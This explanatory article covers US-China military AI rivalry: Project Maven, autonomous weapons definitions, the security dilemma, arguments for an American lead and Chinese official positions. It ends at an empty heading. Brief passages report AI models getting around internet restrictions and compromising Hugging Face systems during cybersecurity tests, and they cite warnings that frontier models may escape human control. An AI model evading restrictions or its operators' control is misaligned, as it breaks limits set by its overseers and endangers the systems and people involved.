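# Military AI competition between China and the West, and the risk of a clash

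## What military AI is, and how the rivalry began

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military work that used to need human judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in hours of video or choosing which incoming missile to shoot down first. China and the United States are both building it into weapons and headquarters, and officials on each side cite the other's programmes to justify their own. "The West" means the United States and its allies in Europe and elsewhere, several of which also have military AI programmes. On the Chinese side, the main actor is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. Some observers fear that the competition could help cause a war. A few describe it as a collision between two technological civilisations, a loose expression that treats each society as a single culture with its own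 values and technology.

US law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The definition covers both chatbots and programs that sort satellite photographs. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called this technology "super intelligence", or SI. The executive order, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute. AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, so the term SI in an American document does not indicate how capable a system is. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI".

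### Weapons, intelligence and targeting software

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, the weapon's sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. Its software compares the reading with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and the weapon attacks if the two match. Navies already use autonomous anti-missile systems on warships to detect and engage incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons do not need AI, and air-defence systems like these generally run on simple rules without it. The ICRC is concerned about a shift towards learning software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and towards using autonomous weapons in populated areas instead of open sea and against people instead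 of missiles.

A drone swarm is many drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having a pilot. It is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because the drones can divide a search area among themselves and still wait for a person to approve each attack.

"Human control" is the usual name for a requirement that a person make or approve a decision to use force, but official texts differ on how much control they require. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US defence department sorts weapons by the operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile guides itself to a ship the crew chose. With a human "on the loop", the weapon finds its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon can find and engage targets without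 an operator selecting them or watching. US policy prohibits none of these, but it requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

Chinese statements are at least as vague. When President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in November 2026, he called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report, published in a Communist Party newspaper, does not specify what would count as human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that writers outside government also add to the confusion by using "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably. Some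 of these phrases concern what a machine can technically do and others concern policy, so two governments could sign the same statement on human control and mean different things by it.

A much larger share of military AI does work other than firing weapons. It analyses intelligence, supports cyber operations (attacks on computer networks and their defence) or supports information operations, which aim to shape what an opponent's commanders or public believe. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with intelligence analysis. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), analysts in 2017 were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, and Maven's software was meant to find those objects. An error by this kind of system can still lead to someone's death, but only after people have acted on it.

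Maven has since become a decision support system, software that gathers data and makes recommendations to a human commander. Such a system may propose targets, estimate the expected harm to civilians or suggest a plan, according to the legal study *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop movements, then compares the available weapons and offers the commander options.

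Maven's largest known test is the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That total averages roughly 430 a day, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax reports from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Neither count shows how many of the targets the software proposed, and the Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind the current system, declined to discuss its performance.

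On that first day a strike also hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and cite US officials who confirmed American involvement. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, argues that operators have so little time to review each recommendation that they will make mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that in his experience unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths well before AI. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most.

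The Iran war also makes the definitions harder to apply. The ICRC does not consider a decision support system an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive. The ICRC's distinction is clear in principle but much less clear in a headquarters where someone approves recommendations faster than they can examine them. The ICRC itself discusses this risk as automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. The American definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive that contains them.

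### Two Chinese terms

Chinese military writing divides modernisation into three stages. The first, mechanisation, gave the army engines and armour. The second, "informatisation", connected its sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and shaped PLA thinking from the 1990s, according to Mayer (2025) in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*. In the third, "intelligentisation", the PLA builds AI into weapons, command, intelligence and logistics. For example, a networked force sends a drone's picture to headquarters within seconds, while an intelligentised force also has software there that identifies what is in the picture and suggests a response.

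The word entered official guidance in 2020. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, from the Chinese politics newsletter Pekingnology, traces it from a speech by Xi in July to a Party planning document in November, which called for the "integrated development" of all three stages. Officials by then considered mechanisation "basically accomplished". The stages therefore overlap, and the PLA is still networking its forces while it adds AI to them. At about the same time, the Pentagon's annual survey of the Chinese military listed cloud computing, quantum information and unmanned systems alongside AI as the technologies behind the shift, according to C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new 'intelligentized' approach to warfare, says Pentagon*. This is all evidence of what the PLA intends and doesn't measure what a Chinese brigade can do.

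Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, calls it the principle on which China's military and defence industry operate. The policy matters more for AI than it did for tanks because commercial companies have much of the talent and data, and a program that recognises delivery vans is similar to one that recognises army trucks.

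The United States also relies on commercial firms, but it does so by contract, and a firm can decline to continue. Google, Maven's first AI contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Anthropic's Claude model later let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over Anthropic's demand that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. Google has meanwhile dropped its restrictions, and Newsmax lists it among the candidates to replace Claude, so one company's refusal may do little more than change the supplier. It is harder to tell from outside whether a Chinese company could refuse in the same way.

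### The security dilemma

When one state takes steps to defend itself, another can feel less safe and arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither state intends to attack.

Suppose that states A and B are each deciding whether to give their drones software that selects targets without an operator. A's scores are as follows, and B's mirror them: 4 if both hold back, 3 if only A builds, 2 if both build, and 0 if only B builds. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but A has to choose without knowing what B is doing. If p is the probability A assigns to B holding back, A's expected score is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for building. Holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds, so A builds even if it thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be holding back. B reasons the same way, so both build and score 2 instead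 of 4, and each can cite the other's drones as evidence that it was right to build.

The numbers are invented, but p matters in practice, and software lowers it. A satellite photograph can show missile silos but not whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and an update could change that behavior overnight. If inspectors could somehow see the code, p would rise and the problem might go away.

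That hope depends on the 3. If it were 5, being the only one to build would beat mutual restraint, and A would build no matter how sure it was of B. Inspection alone would then not stop A from building. One of the main disagreements is over which version fits the real rivals, and official statements can be found to support either. American defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, which sounds like the first version. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump, speaking of AI in general in September 2026, said "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", which sounds much more like the second. China is no easier to classify, because its leader calls for human control while the Party has written intelligentisation into its plans.

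An arms race is a build-up in which rivals each expand their forces in response to the other, faster than they otherwise would. The ICRC says one is under way in new military technologies, including AI. Proving that would require at least a rough estimate of what each side would have built anyway.

The dilemma is most dangerous when it involves nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons could survive an attack for it to strike back. A state that trusts this capability has little reason to fire first. If its leaders suspect that a rival's AI can track their submarines and mobile launchers, they may add warheads or plan to launch sooner, even if the suspicion is wrong.

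### From the Third Offset to the summits of 2026

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, began what became known as the Third Offset, an effort to make up for rivals' growing forces with better technology. The United States had done this before, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided ones. Autonomy and AI soon became central to the effort.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a strategy board game that originated in China. Strategists in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) saw the match as a sign of what machines might do in military command.

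The Pentagon set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. That July, China's government published a national AI plan that included military-civil fusion and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two came less than three months apart, so neither seems to have been a considered reply to the other.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, citing Chinese military modernisation as one reason. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, added their own controls in 2023.

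On 3 September 2025 China marked the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War with a parade in Beijing, where the PLA showed unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles among its new weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims and the United States arms, could push the two countries into "conflict", according to The Straits Times' *Five takeaways from Trump and Xi's superpower summit*. Their White House meeting on 24 September launched a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department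 had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

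## The case for staying ahead of China

The most influential Western answer to the security dilemma is to get ahead of China and stay ahead. Supporters argue that China is building forces that could take Taiwan and defeat any American forces sent to stop them. They think AI could decide such a war, because the side that finds targets faster and replaces its losses with cheap machines would wear the other down. They also expect China to continue even if the United States held back. They conclude that peace depends on a Western lead so large that no Chinese leader expects to win.

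For anyone who accepts all of that, slowing down is the reckless choice. Fox News' *China military reaches 'war footing' with new missile silos* reports a congressional commission's 2025 warning that a war over Taiwan could wipe out up to 10 per cent of world output and carry a "cataclysmic" risk of nuclear escalation. Wasting money on a few thousand drones that are never used would do far less harm than such a war.

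### China's plans for Taiwan

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) describes the Chinese threat at length. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security, and all 12 members voted for the report. They found that China was rapidly improving its ability to invade Taiwan, and that the PLA could turn a routine exercise into a blockade or invasion "with almost no advance warning". They say the PLA's wider aim is to be able to defeat "strong enemies" such as the United States, partly by blinding American satellites at the start of a war.

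A year later, the Commission reported that Xi's purges of the military had not stopped its progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, according to Gertz in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. In a second part, Gertz adds that the Pentagon believes China's nuclear weapons now also serve to keep American forces out of a conventional war over the island.

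Much of this is on record. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that in 2025 the PLA held its largest exercise around the island in three decades. But having a readiness date doesn't mean Beijing has decided to attack. The commissioners themselves saw "no indication" of an imminent invasion in 2025 and thought Beijing still hoped to make Taiwan give in without a fight. It is even harder to judge whether the PLA would win, because it has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

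### Speed and numbers

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an invasion fleet would be exposed for hours while it crossed. The defenders would have to find the ships, tell troop carriers from decoys and assign weapons to them before they landed, and software could do that sorting faster than staff officers. Jamming makes autonomy more valuable, because an autonomous drone can finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot. The same tools would help an attacker find Taiwan's mobile missile launchers and American ships on their way to defend the island.

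Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril, is more worried about munitions stockpiles. He said on CBS's *60 Minutes* in May 2025 that in war games against China, the United States runs out of munitions in eight days. He wants weapons simple enough for ordinary factories to mass-produce, with software that lets one person supervise many of them. He also wants America's allies to have them, so that they become "prickly porcupines" that nobody wants to attack.

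Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. In his 2024 manifesto, *The Defense Reformation*, he wrote that the West was in an "undeclared state of emergency" and had already lost its power to deter, citing Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's fortified islands in the South China Sea. He argues that a single buyer with a handful of suppliers gets expensive weapons slowly, so he would make both the suppliers and the military services compete.

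A munitions shortage is only partly an AI problem, since an ordinary missile factory would also ease it, and a better American model would not by itself produce more drones. If the number of weapons decides the war, China may have the advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's openly available AI models and its dominance in manufacturing reinforce each other, because cheap models spread quickly through factories, logistics and robotics.

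Claims about how much AI would matter in a Taiwan war are forecasts. The Commission worded its own as one in 2025, when it listed AI among "over-the-horizon technologies" that "could accelerate" China's military capabilities. The war on Iran showed how fast a force using Maven can strike, but Iran was a far weaker opponent than China would be.

### Would China hold back too?

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued against restraint in a *New York Times* essay in July 2023. A few months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Karp replied that America's adversaries would not wait for such debates to finish: "They will proceed." In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that software is replacing nuclear weapons as the means of deterrence, so engineers who refuse military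 work leave their own country exposed.

Trump made a similar argument in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the next day he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI, wins". He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he also thought that winning would help deal with AI's risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". After Xi's visit later that month, Trump repeated that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

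All of them assume that the chance of China matching American restraint is close to zero. In the earlier drone example, when p is that low, the state builds the drones even if it would have preferred mutual restraint.

They have some evidence for the assumption. American intelligence agencies judge that China aims to replace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. China is also expanding its nuclear forces faster than any other country while rejecting arms talks, as the Commission observed in 2026. Its chairman, Randall Schriver, says Beijing uses "constructive strategic stability" to mean restraint by the United States and freedom of action for China, Gertz reports. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, considers an agreement on AI "extremely unlikely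 today". But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he says Washington can take steps now to make one more likely later.

The nuclear comparison gives the case only limited support. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the United States has several thousand. A country that far behind has an obvious reason to refuse limits, since they would keep it behind. The same reason applies to AI for as long as China trails. The American lead is meant to make up for China's unwillingness to negotiate, but it may also be one cause of that unwillingness.

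The danger to Taiwan also doesn't by itself justify Trump's refusal. The argument in September was about how fast companies should improve their most powerful general models, and a government could slow that work while buying drones as fast as factories could make them. Taiwan is a reason for "no brakes" only if the country with the best general model will also have the best army.

### What the Commission wants Congress to do

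In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its *Recommendations* define AGI as AI that at least equals human abilities in every kind of thinking, then add that it "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard. The Commission recommended that Congress allow multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give the project's suppliers a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which moves an order to the front of the queue.

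It is unclear whether China is trying to build AGI first. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, the United States could reach AGI first while China gets ahead at equipping factories and brigades with AI. A supporter of the programme might answer that the United States has all the more reason to hurry, because nobody else is pursuing AGI. That argument holds only if AGI would be decisive, which no one can show in advance.

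The Commission put a 2025 recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still supports the crash programme. In public, the commissioners proposed a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. They also wanted the Pentagon to report on whether it could meet its obligations to Taiwan while also facing Russia, Iran or North Korea, and suggested renting out access to advanced chips through the cloud instead of selling them.

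Renting out access to chips also has a weakness, because a provider can cut off a customer only if it knows who the customer is. The Commission's 2026 report describes Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in third countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* reports that the 30 recommendations of 2026 include better protection for sensitive data, more semiconductor production and help for Taiwan in resisting Chinese pressure.

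### Who gets paid

Karp, Sankar and Luckey all sell what they recommend. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. Anduril has sold attack drones to Taiwan. The roles of seller, adviser and customer also overlap. Jacob Helberg was a senior adviser to Karp while he sat on the Commission that called for the AGI programme. In June 2025 the Army made Sankar a lieutenant colonel in its reserve.

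None of this refutes them, since the size of the PLA's exercises doesn't depend on who describes them. But it is a reason to be cautious about claims outsiders can't check, such as how well the companies' drones would work under Chinese jamming, and to ask about measures that earn these companies nothing, such as a crisis hotline. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, is just as suspicious of the executives who want to slow down. According to WYSO, he says they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

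### Drexel's argument from safety

Bill Drexel supports an American lead for safety reasons that don't depend on Taiwan. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he considers how AI could contribute to catastrophes in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear systems, or escape its operators' control. He thinks China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of that danger, even though its government regulates AI. An accident with a very powerful system could harm people far outside the country that built it, so on this view a Chinese lead is riskier for everyone, including people in China.

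Drexel does not expect diplomacy to fix this. He rates the prospects for cooperation with China as low on the conduct of war and medium-low on catastrophic risks. He also worries about parity, because he expects two closely matched rivals, one of them uncooperative, to keep lowering their standards to gain ground. He concludes that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority" and spread American AI to other countries.

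China's history offers some support for Drexel's argument. Officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, and the government hid the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam, which killed tens of thousands of people, for years. But these are only analogies for AI laboratories, and some of the most direct evidence from 2026 comes from American companies. OpenAI said that during cybersecurity tests in July its models got around internet restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Anthropic has reported similar incidents. Drexel could fairly reply that the American companies disclosed their failures and that a Chinese company might have hidden them. But if Chinese companies might hide accidents, a lack of reported ones is very weak evidence about which country is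 safer.

### How long would a lead last?

The case for superiority is much weaker if the lead is short. Drexel concedes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was brief. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, and the Soviets tested theirs in 1949. Trump said America leads in AI by "at least a year" and perhaps two, CBS News reported. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the best American models are three to seven months ahead of China's open ones, but notes that Chinese companies also run models that outsiders haven't seen.

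The article also argues that a margin of this size matters little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. The lead that matters in a war is the lead in models plus any extra time the PLA needs, compared with the Pentagon, to put a new model into service. If the Pentagon needed 30 months and the PLA 24, a seven-month lead in models would become a one-month lead in the field, and a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit. These adoption times are invented, and the PLA may well need longer than the Pentagon, in which case the American lead in the field would be larger than its lead in models. Either way, spending on faster adoption might do more for deterrence than spending on a better model.

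Even a large lead may not deter an adversary. In late 1950 China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army into Korea to fight the United States, which had hundreds. A lead isn't always necessary, either. Taiwan could deter an invasion with enough mines, missiles and drones to sink the fleet, even if the PLA's software were just as good. This is Luckey's porcupine argument, and it applies to both sides. If China and the United States could each sink whatever the other sent across the sea, neither would gain much by starting a war, so they could deter each other without either being ahead.

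The Commission's own warnings partly support this. In 2026 it said that the next 24 months could shape relations between China and Taiwan for years, and that the Trump administration's delay of arms sales was weakening Taiwan's deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *中国、対日圧力を多角化*. The US could deliver those weapons without a better AI model.

Amodei, by contrast, wants American companies to be able to slow down without losing their lead while governments seek verifiable agreements with China. To make this possible, he wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The Commission's finding that the remaining gap in computing power is mainly due to American export restrictions, reported by UA.News, gives this plan some support. How much safety work the plan would allow depends on the size of the lead. If China kept its pace, a six-month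 delay would use up half of a one-year lead, but it would turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit.

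## How China explains its military AI

The Chinese government disputes nearly every premise of the case for an American lead. It says the United States is turning AI into a weapon, while China is modernising its forces only as far as its own defence requires. The fullest official statement of this position is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. Unlike the white papers of 1995 and 2005, it has a chapter on AI, cyberspace and outer space, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

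### The official case

In the white paper, the government describes a policy of "striking only after being attacked" and states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It wants people to bear final responsibility for the use of force and "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control, but does not explain which systems are relevant. It blames the tension on "a certain country", plainly the United States, which it accuses of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", leaving arms control agreements and placing intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific.

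These complaints have a factual basis. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2019 it left the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the northern Philippines. Drexel openly recommends superiority. American forces have also used Maven to help bomb Iran. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that China spent about $314 billion on its military in 2024, less than a third of the American $997 billion.

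Victor Gao made the charge more bluntly at a conference in Malaysia in September 2026. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI", in everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao is vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, so he wasn't speaking for the government. He said China would never allow any country to dominate AI, and suggested that China's control of rare earths, the metals used in many electronic and military components, could hold the Americans back. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs agreed with much of this, and described the United States as under the influence of a "military-industrial-digital complex", according to La República's *China desafía a Estados Unidos en la carrera por la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

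Gao is right about what the United States is doing, but China is doing it too. Five weeks before Gao spoke, Xi called for wider military use of unmanned and intelligent technology.

Chinese scholars usually start with US export controls on chips. Washington justifies these partly by pointing to the PLA, but from China they look like an attempt to hold back the whole country. An article from Fudan University traces how the controls spread from single products to "the entire process" that produces China's most advanced AI. According to the article, the second Trump administration has gone further and is now competing to dominate the global AI ecosystem. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) adds that even approved sales worry Beijing, because the chips must pass through the United States for testing and someone could tamper with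 them there. Chinese appeals for openness are also self-interested. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* points out that China still depends on others.

Many Chinese statements also present China as the side that has to catch up. China is far behind in private AI investment, where America's total is roughly 23 times China's, but its models are much closer to America's. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a widely used ranking, according to Stanford figures that the second Fudan article cites.

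The promise not to race is also weaker than it sounds. The government says it develops military AI in line with "global military revolution trends", among other things. The United States sets many of those trends, so China could match whatever the Americans build and still say it was not racing.

### Paralysing the enemy's system

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University study, reports that the Pentagon believes "system destruction warfare" is probably the main theory behind how the PLA fights. The theory treats a modern force as a system in which sensors find targets, networks carry the data, command posts make decisions and weapons act on them. The PLA would attack the sensors, networks and command posts that let the enemy's ships and aircraft work together, instead of destroying the ships and aircraft one by one.

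A simple calculation shows the appeal of jamming an enemy's communications. To sink a ship near Taiwan, an American force might need four steps to work: a satellite spots the ship, a relay passes on the picture, a headquarters assigns a weapon and the missile hits. If each step works nine times in ten, the whole chain works about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If half the missiles are destroyed, each remaining missile still has a 66 per cent chance. Jamming the relay until it works only one time in ten cuts the chance to about 7 per cent for every missile that depends on it.

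These numbers are invented, and real networks have spare routes. With three relays, each jammed just as badly but failing independently, at least one would work 27 per cent of the time, and the chain's success rate would recover to about 20 per cent. So the attacker needs to know which parts of the system have no substitute, and those may change by the hour as the enemy moves and repairs its equipment.

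The PLA wants AI to help find an enemy's weak points. Probasco and colleagues describe this as "multi-domain precision warfare", China's "core operational concept". Software would combine data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks to identify the weak points. Commanders would then choose how to attack each one, perhaps with a missile, a jammer or a cyberattack, and the software would assess the results and start again. American officers call this cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and the Chinese and American armed forces are both trying to make theirs faster.

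Chinese state television has shown an exercise in which an early-warning aircraft identified the opposing side's intentions despite jamming and decoys, then guided other aircraft in an attack on a command node, according to Global Times' *Official documentary reveals PLA Air Force intelligent strike-planning system*. The PLA's website, China Military Online, has also carried an article on how intelligent tools are changing the methods for disabling such nodes.

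The basic idea is not unique to China. The American-led coalition opened the 1991 Gulf War by bombing Iraqi radars, telephone exchanges and command bunkers, and PLA strategists studied that campaign closely.

### Doubts about officers

Almost nobody now serving in the PLA has fought in a large war. Chinese military newspapers have complained for about a decade of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, reach a decision, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Decision support software is meant to help with nearly all of these tasks. Many armed forces want it, but Probasco and colleagues find that it matters especially to the PLA, which hopes it will compensate for weaknesses in the officer corps.

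The air force's new strike-planning system shows what this could mean in practice. In a large operation, planners may have to choose among hundreds of targets, coordinate dozens of formations and arrange several waves of attack, which Global Times says conventional methods cannot do quickly enough. The system passed a final live-fire test, then helped more than 100 tactical units make synchronised strikes in an exercise, and the air force now uses it in several kinds of mission. All of this comes from a state broadcaster's documentary, which is fair evidence that the system exists but doesn't establish how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

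Software may also do little to make up for inexperience. An officer who can't judge a situation will struggle to notice when the software is wrong, and the PLA has fought no recent war that could provide data for training or checking a model. A November 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, describes forces that would learn during the fighting by analysing the enemy in real time and correcting their own weaknesses. That idea has appeal for an army with so little experience, but such a force would still begin the war untested, and the first days might matter most.

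### Xi's instruction

On 30 July 2026 Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, on modernising the armed forces. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he urged more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the information network, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions. Xi chairs the commission that commands the PLA, so officers have to treat this as an instruction.

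It is less clear what he told them to build. "Gradually" sets no deadline, and China has no official definition of intelligentised war, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese analysis that treats the definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel at China's National Defence University, as representative. Li defines it as integrated war in every domain, including cyberspace and the human mind, fought with intelligent weapons and matching tactics over a network of connected devices. That definition might cover anything from a few drones on a better network to an army that hands most of its targeting to machines.

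Xi spent much of the same session talking about obedience to the Party. "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command," he said, according to Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026), and he called for a deeper fight against corruption in the military. According to the Japanese analysis, the Party still distrusts AI. That seems plausible, because leaders who worry about disloyal generals have little reason to trust a weapon that chooses its own targets.

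This gives China a motive for human control that is unrelated to humanitarian law and may be more dependable than a diplomatic promise. But political control from the top doesn't mean that a person checks each target. A general could obey Beijing and still order a swarm to attack every vehicle in a valley.

### Speed and its critics

Chinese military writers mostly argue for going faster. In October 2026 *PLA Daily* opened an article on intelligentisation with Friedrich Engels's argument that new technology forces armies to change how they fight, often against their commanders' will. Karp's argument that America's adversaries "will proceed" similarly implies that an army cannot opt out. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military affairs expert, told Global Times that the strike-planning system shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it, and that this could become an advantage across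 a whole campaign.

Many civilian scholars are more worried. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the American analyst Gregory Allen reported that Chinese officials and scholars feared an AI arms race and accidental escalation. In *Governing AI before it governs us*, Jia and Wang (2026) want people to stay accountable for goals, limits and final decisions. They would begin international cooperation with technical safety standards, which states could accept despite their political differences. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese and US experts agree AI use defence sector must be restricted*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks rules for military AI could be common ground with the United States. Since 2019, his centre, CISS, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

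The sharpest warning came from the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, which published an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, on 16 November 2026. Qing writes that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions, which Zhang considers an advantage, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a digest on 27 November.

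Two months earlier, in September, American executives warned that AI could destroy humanity, and China dismissed the talk as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thought Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. An article from CISS treats "existential risks" from frontier models as an American framing that makes American companies essential partners in solving the problem. Yet a Party journal has adopted the same concern about existential risk.

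The warning, however, takes up only a few lines of a long essay, much of which concerns developing countries' access to AI and the harm done by export controls. Qing wants AI to remain under human control but does not call on the PLA to slow down or give up any weapon, so the PLA can keep building military AI without contradicting the essay. For now, the essay recommends cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and leaves limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue.

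### What counts as an attack

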